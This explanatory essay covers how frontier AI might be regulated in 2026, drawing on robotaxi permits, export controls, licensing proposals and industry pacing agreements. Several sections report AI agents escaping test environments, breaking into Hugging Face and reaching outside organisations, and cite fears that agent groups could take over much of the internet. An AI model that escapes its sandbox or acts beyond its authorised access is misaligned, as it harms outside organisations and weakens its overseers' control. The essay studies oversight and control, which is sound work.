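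On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, the DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's two driverless permits, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds, along with unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could keep working on the problem. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

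The permit still let the regulator restrict the technology when it was in much wider use. On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's permit to carry passengers and its driverless testing permit, but does not affect its service on ordinary streets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) says that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the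 problems. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, explains that Waymo also took its cars off freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

Most of the six questions have favourable answers for robotaxis. There are few operators, the cars need public roads, anyone can film a bad manoeuvre, and passengers can take an ordinary taxi instead. Responsibility is less clear. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the DMV shares authority with California's Public Utilities Commission. San Francisco had asked the commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before allowing them to expand, and was still asking it to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion when the DMV suspended Cruise's vehicles.

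Drones are the closest comparison to robotaxis, since both are vehicles used in public and overseen by an agency with existing powers. Commercial drone pilots, who needed federal approval from the start, seem to have complied better than hobbyists, who had to register only after drones had become popular. Early regulation may have helped, but commercial pilots are also easier to find and check. Robotaxi companies are even easier to find and check, so we cannot tell how much early regulation contributed to their good compliance.

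## Which controls still fit frontier AI

California's regulators dealt with robotaxis one stage at a time, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them, is at several stages at once. A leading company sells its current models to millions of people, tries out unreleased ones internally and trains the next, while anyone can download models that other companies published months ago. Whether it is too late to control AI therefore depends on which of these models a regulator wants to control.

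| Object | What someone can still do | Who can do it | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model on the company's own servers | Change it, limit its users or switch it off | The company, or a government that can punish it | Usage records, outside testing |
| An open-weight model | Act against websites and businesses that offer it, but not recall copies | Governments, hosting sites | Usually after somebody misuses it |
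| A model used only inside the company | Confine it or stop using it | The company; regulators' powers are in dispute | Staff, victims or the company's own report |
| The next training run | Delay, shrink or cancel it | The company | Records of spending and chip use |
| Chips and data centres | Refuse an export licence, a building permit or a power connection | Governments, suppliers, local voters | Customs checks, inspections, electricity use |

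### A model on its maker's servers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, as Facebook can with its feed. It can also give different customers different versions. For example, on 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to paying subscribers. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is available only to users Anthropic has approved.

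Under staged access, a developer lets some users do more with a model than others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards automatically pass many questions about hacking or biology to older, less capable models, but security teams and life scientists can apply for looser limits. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

Staged access gives defenders time to prepare. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Those organisations could look for flaws in their own software before everyone else had the same tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the delay was short, with the company making a model of the same class public, with safeguards, less than three months later.

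In effect, the company issues its own licences and can change the terms whenever it likes. The safeguards also inconvenience honest users, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. A filter that stopped only obvious attacks would miss some disguised ones.

### An open-weight model

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up both of these powers. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers of such models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that malicious users can frequently remove the safeguards with very little computing power. A regulator can still act against websites that host the model and businesses that sell services built on it, but it can do nothing about a copy on a private computer, as US officials discovered with PGP.

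The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months, which limits what any control on closed models can achieve. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got Fable 5, the first public version of Fable, to find several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then tried the same task on weaker models, and one of them, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws and wrote an equivalent exploit (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

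Kimi K2.7 could also do the task, so blocking it on Fable 5 would have protected nobody from a determined attacker. The task was fairly easy, so this does not show that Kimi K2.7 is as good at hacking as Fable 5. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. Restrictions on the strongest closed models are therefore temporary, and their value depends on what defenders do with the extra months.

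### A model that stays inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In both cases, work that was officially still in the laboratory affected outsiders.

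The European Commission's AI Office is using these incidents to test its new powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, order them to correct problems, restrict the sale of their models in the EU and fine them up to 3% of their annual sales. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report quoting people who said formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

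The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers presumably had planned trials in mind, and nobody planned for these agents to reach real systems. Several lawyers think the exemption protects the companies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly instead.

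The exemption usefully lets a university or start-up try out an idea without asking the EU for permission. But if the lawyers are right, the Act applies in full only after release, when a model is hardest to withdraw. Lawmakers could narrow the exemption to cover tests only while they stay contained, and require a prompt report of any escape.

### The next training run

Companies don't need government permission to train a model in the United States or the EU. Laws can still single out the largest training runs by the number of calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations a second, 20,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in about six days and California's in about 58.

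The number of calculations used to train a model is known before anyone knows what the model can do, so it is useful early on. But it measures effort, and the link between effort and ability keeps changing. Ball points out that thresholds written before 2024 missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate the whole company, including its internal models and security, instead of individual models. That would also cover the kind of testing that went wrong in the summer. A company can cancel a run at any time, and some leading companies now propose to slow their runs together.

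### Chips and data centres

Chips are better suited to input controls than anything else in AI, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and nobody can download a copy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls these controls a major contributor to the American lead. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves and jointly deny them to adversaries.

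His company competes with the Chinese developers whom the controls hold back, so he also has a commercial interest in the controls. The evidence for them is mixed. Chinese companies still produce models only some months behind, but they might be closer without the controls. Export controls also don't limit what an American company trains with chips it bought legally.

Data centres are easy to find and need local approval. On 3 November 2026 US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. That may be part of it, but a higher electricity bill is reason enough for a household to object. He accepts that AI companies should pay for the increases in bills.

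Local votes against data centres can delay construction and make it more expensive, but they are a poor safety tool. They affect the storage of hospital records as much as a dangerous training run, and the company can look for another town. In 1977, by contrast, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set conditions on the gene-splicing research itself.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe the risks of new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same few measures, including safety frameworks,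 public disclosure and risk assessments, recur in state bills and foreign laws.

Neither state law lets officials block a model. Both depend on publicity and fines, and California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's fullest duties, that is less than a day's revenue. Publicity may be the stronger penalty, because journalists, employees and courts can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

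Congress might replace state AI laws before anyone learns how well they work. A bipartisan House draft would suspend them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

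### One model, from training to recall

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under this order, companies can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for developing or releasing models, but ten days later the government forced a company to recall a model.

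| Stage of Fable 5 | What happened | Who could stop a model at this stage today |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trained one model for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Testing | US and British government testers, private groups and staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards | Anthropic; testers can only advise, and the European Commission's power is in dispute |
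| Release, 9 June | The public got Fable 5, and a few security partners got Mythos 5 | Anthropic; the Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
| Recall, 12 June | The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model | Anthropic, the Commerce Department, the Commission within the EU |
| Return, 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide after the government lifted the order | The same three |

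The government acted after learning how the Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Its letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everybody. It objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people".

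The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials once used the same branch of law to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Export controls worked far better against a model on a company's own servers, because Anthropic could withdraw the service everywhere in one evening.

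During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The public had lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks over something weaker models could also do.

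The episode shows that a government can still stop a released model quickly, and how badly things can go when officials have no agreed measure of danger. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion.

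### The case for an aircraft-style licence

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Amodei wants the government to share the last of those decisions. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which the FAA must certify before airlines can fly them. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers:

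- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a release, or reverse one, if the tests showed unacceptable risk.

Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain why he did not ask for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would have forced companies to do useless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. He now thinks the hacking ability of Mythos Preview has settled the question. The drawback of waiting is that a regulator created today would start with products that people already depend on.

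A companion proposal by Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under one of its enforcement options, an agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could fine the company, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. Lawmakers could also make the agency go to court first, except in an emergency. Under such a process, the June order would have needed a published reason and a chance to appeal.

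OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, is weaker on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluators could not block a release.

One objection is that large companies would use the licence to their own advantage. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the regulated firms, because each has far more at stake than any voter. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this by exempting small companies, but the largest companies could still shape the tests, which they understand better than any official. Companies might also choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases, and that a common fund pay them. Without such measures, evaluators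 would have much the same incentives as the auditors who certified chemical companies.

A licensing requirement can cover a Chinese company that sells its model as a service in the United States, just as the FAA can refuse a foreign aeroplane, but it cannot control open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models remain some months behind the frontier, licensing would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by roughly that long. The delay would help more against hacking, because programmers can repair flaws in the meantime. Amodei warns that attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders with biological weapons, and a few months would do little to change that.

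The most serious weakness is the tests. An aircraft's design stays fixed after certification, and engineers understand what makes a wing break. AI companies update their models almost weekly, by Ball's account, and researchers do not fully understand how the models work. A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but a test that finds no danger proves much less. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a general way round its safeguards, yet the government learned of a narrow one within three days of release. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that most of what a licensing system needs, including workable thresholds and institutions to assess models, does not exist yet. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation is immature.

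Unreliable tests are a reason not to treat a licence as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to do without licences, because an authority can also use a licence to act on what it learns after granting it. California used its robotaxi permits this way against Cruise and Waymo, without stopping all of their operations. For AI, the power to suspend part of a service may matter more than the test before release. To use that power, regulators would need access to incident reports and usage records, and a rule about which abilities justify a suspension.

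### Private certifiers

Ball doubts that one central regulator could keep up with AI or stay clear of political pressure. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI companies, with each body free to use its own methods. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that met their certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Competing certifiers could try different tests and drop those that failed, which is useful when nobody knows which tests work.

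The drawback of Ball's plan is that it would limit lawsuits, one of the few tools that grow stronger as a technology spreads, as the social media trials showed. Someone harmed by a customer's misuse could lose the right to sue the developer because the developer held a certificate that might prove worthless. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract business, but each certifier would still need companies to choose it.

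Amodei would also allow private evaluators, but the government would authorise and inspect them and keep the power to block a model. This is closer to the nuclear industry's system, in which a regulator backs private inspectors. Victims could still sue, because Anthropic's proposal rules out legal immunity for companies that comply. A company could decline to join Ball's scheme, but it could not opt out of Amodei's and still sell its models in the country.

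## Slowing frontier AI by agreement among companies already selling it

Congress has not created the licence that Amodei wants, and the companies it would cover already sell models to many millions of people. Since the summer of 2026 some of their leaders have proposed pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability without stopping development. Developers who agreed on restraint have usually done so before they had a product, as the gene splicers did in 1974, so this attempt is unusually late. By early December it had led to several statements, a signed accord and outside evaluators working inside at least one company, but no agreed limit.

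### A set of principles and a letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought AI researchers to the conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. The researchers agreed on 23 principles. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI able to improve itself should be strictly controlled. The signatories included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Signing was easy because nobody could name a specific act that would break either principle.

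In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose the pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who was then setting up his AI company, xAI.

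No company paused in response to the 2023 letter. It specified how long a pause should last but did not define "more powerful", and a developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be until after training it. Most signatories worked outside the leading companies and had nothing to stop doing, whereas the scientists who asked for a pause in 1974 were giving up their own experiments. A pause would also have hurt the leader most, since rivals could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4.

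Amodei still thinks the letter "made little sense" at the time, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is weaker on the letter's other aim, because laboratories could have started training auditors and writing rules without better models.

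### The employees' request

By 2026 the companies were warning that AI might soon take over much of the work of building AI, known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026 chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki lowered that goal to AI doing "a significant fraction" of the research alongside people. They also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

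The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta's AI division. They warned that AI capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not promise to slow down or ask anyone else to. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. The request was modest enough for employees of rival companies to sign together. The signers also correctly identified a gap in the 2023 letter,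 which had included no way to check that a competitor had stopped.

### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI paused training on its own for two weeks from late July, after its agents broke out of a test environment that month and attacked Hugging Face. It announced better security on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent under test reached the internet without permission. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped running its most capable models and would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

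This pause had some of the features that made the one in 1974 work. It covered a defined activity at one company, and work allowed during the pause could meet the condition for ending it. But OpenAI alone judged whether it had met that condition. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed with internet access blocked (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. If that is right, the public learned three weeks late that the pause had ended.

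OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. These pauses to fix faults show that a company can stop training its next model without withdrawing the products it already sells, but not that it would accept a slowdown lasting a year.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

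Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside safety assessors ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
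3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depended on rivals and governments.

Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). All three endorsed a general idea in posts on X, none of which included a date or a limit. Altman made one specific promise, that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

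### Evaluators with office passes

An embedded evaluator would have a desk, an access badge and a company laptop, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) adds that the evaluators at Anthropic would see what its own risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

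Comparing AI evaluators to bank supervisors makes the scheme look stronger than it is. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while an evaluator whose findings a company dislikes can only publish them. The right to publish is still valuable. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, AI evaluators in the United States have no regulator to back them, so they have to rely more on publicity.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The company plans to bring in several organisations, which makes it harder for any one of them to become too friendly with it. The next thing to look for is a published report that includes something Anthropic would have preferred to leave out.

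On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

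Outsiders cannot tell who is right, since a company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from friendly visitors. But Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Evaluators learn a lot from staff who tell them where to look, and staff will say less if they are unsure what they could be fired for. Before evaluators move in, a company should write down what employees may tell them and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

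### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it will hack systems it was not meant to touch.
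2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

Banks use a similar arrangement. Managers find it harder to withhold information from a board that hears directly from an outside auditor. But the reports go to the company's own directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards.

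The accord creates no legal duties, though its text mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company could satisfy all four layers while training its next model as fast as it can, so the accord is best understood as an agreement on auditing.

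### Choosing a number to limit

In his November essay Amodei outlined legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and it would slow the frontier as a whole. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic says it has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, but its rivals would have to comply only if Congress passed a law.

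A speed limit on AI development requires a way to measure progress. Pachocki suggested such a limit in late November, and on 30 November Altman and Brockman built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

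The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. Suppose two models read the same four words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Probability of all four | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 4 |
| Newer model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 2.8 |

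Perplexity here is 1 divided by the fourth root of the combined probability, because there are four words. The older model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum that models may not go below. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called loss, which here falls from 1.39 to 1.04.

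Developers already calculate this figure for every model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is a good candidate for one measure among several and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures, which help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

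Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss misses much of a model's ability, which now comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could also game the figure, and a cap on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

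Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of ability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to closed models, particularly once companies put all their effort into the uncapped stage.

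Halving the speed would still be a large effect for such a simple rule. The harder part of OpenAI's proposal is deciding when a company may pass a limit. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and no one has a numerical measure of that. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

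Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests watching three other things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer to the danger Amodei describes, but only someone inside the company can confirm them, and they are harder to compare between companies. For example, companies might differ in how they count work that an AI suggests and a researcher approves.

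| Step in 2026 | Promise or request | What binds | What outsiders can check | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Government help to build tools for pacing | Nothing | Whether governments begin the work | Early US steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| OpenAI's pauses, July and September | Resume only with better safeguards | OpenAI's own decision | Little beyond what OpenAI publishes | Two pauses, of about two weeks and 11 days |
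| Embedded evaluators, September | Employee-like access and freedom to publish | Public commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators' reports | Work has begun at Anthropic |
| White House accord, September | Four layers of controls and audits | Signatures | Whether a company names its auditor and board committee | Six companies signed |
| Amodei's five principles, November | A federal law, including speed limits | Nothing until Congress acts | The text of a bill | Anthropic reports first voluntary steps |
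| Capability limits, November and December | Pass a limit only with adequate safeguards | Nothing | Loss figures, if someone verifies them | OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs |

### Competitors who agree to do less

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, six days after the endorsements of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

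Public agreement among several executives about a danger is weak evidence of a secret deal. The suit still matters because the legal risk grows as a promise becomes more useful. A vague statement is fairly safe in court, but a contract in which four companies cap their models and fine whoever exceeds the cap looks much more like the conduct the law forbids. The chemical industry had the same trouble punishing members who broke its safety code.

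Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Both positions make sense for different steps. A company can admit evaluators or publish its loss curve without asking anybody, but signing a shared cap without legal cover would be reckless. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for everyone would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

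Investors are another obstacle. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned buyers that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who pay that price will expect fast growth. OpenAI has delayed its own public share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", which is a real concession, though it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

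### How much time a lead can buy

The most common objection to pacing is that Chinese developers will not slow down. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. He also accepts, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead.

The arithmetic shows how tight that constraint is. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese ones keep moving at today's speed.

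| American speed, compared with today | Months until the lead is gone | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 6 months |
| 50% | 12 | 6 months |
| 0% (full pause) | 6 | 6 months |

Whether the companies slow down or stop, they can delay the frontier by only six months in total before their rivals catch up. That is less than the year or two Amodei wants. He would need either a longer lead, which is one reason he supports export controls on chips, or an agreement with China.

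These figures may be too pessimistic. American companies have unreleased models, so their true lead could be longer. Chinese developers also learn from what American companies publish and sell, so slowing American companies might slow them too. But nobody knows by how much, so it would be risky for a government to rely on this.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban plainly dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side with a deterrent, according to ABC News. Inspectors could count missile silos by satellite, but training runs happen inside buildings that also do ordinary computing. As a first step,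 the two governments have been working on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would not slow AI development in either country.

### Capture and weakness

On the night Amodei's essay was published, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that the leading companies might want rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

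The suspicion is fair, since the companies would help write any rules and would gain if a slowdown kept them ahead of their rivals. But it does not fit the proposals perfectly, because limits on the most capable models would fall first on the companies that make them. OpenAI also gave something up by pausing and by delaying its share sale. However, a security repair is not the kind of slowdown that Amodei described. A company would answer Sacks by holding back a model that it could safely sell, or that it merely cannot prove safe, while a rival releases one.

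Others think the measures are too weak to matter. Newsroom America summarises a *Newsweek* commentary arguing that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Several Anthropic employees publicly supported him.

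Amodei replies that responsible conduct spreads because job candidates and customers reward it and other companies then copy it. He says this has happened repeatedly since he founded Anthropic. Altman's promise to admit evaluators, made within days of Anthropic's, is an example. Such copying works best for measures that cost little. Badges and laptops for evaluators are cheap for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, whereas a six-month delay could lose it customers to a competitor.

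### Asking a court or Congress to stop it

On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

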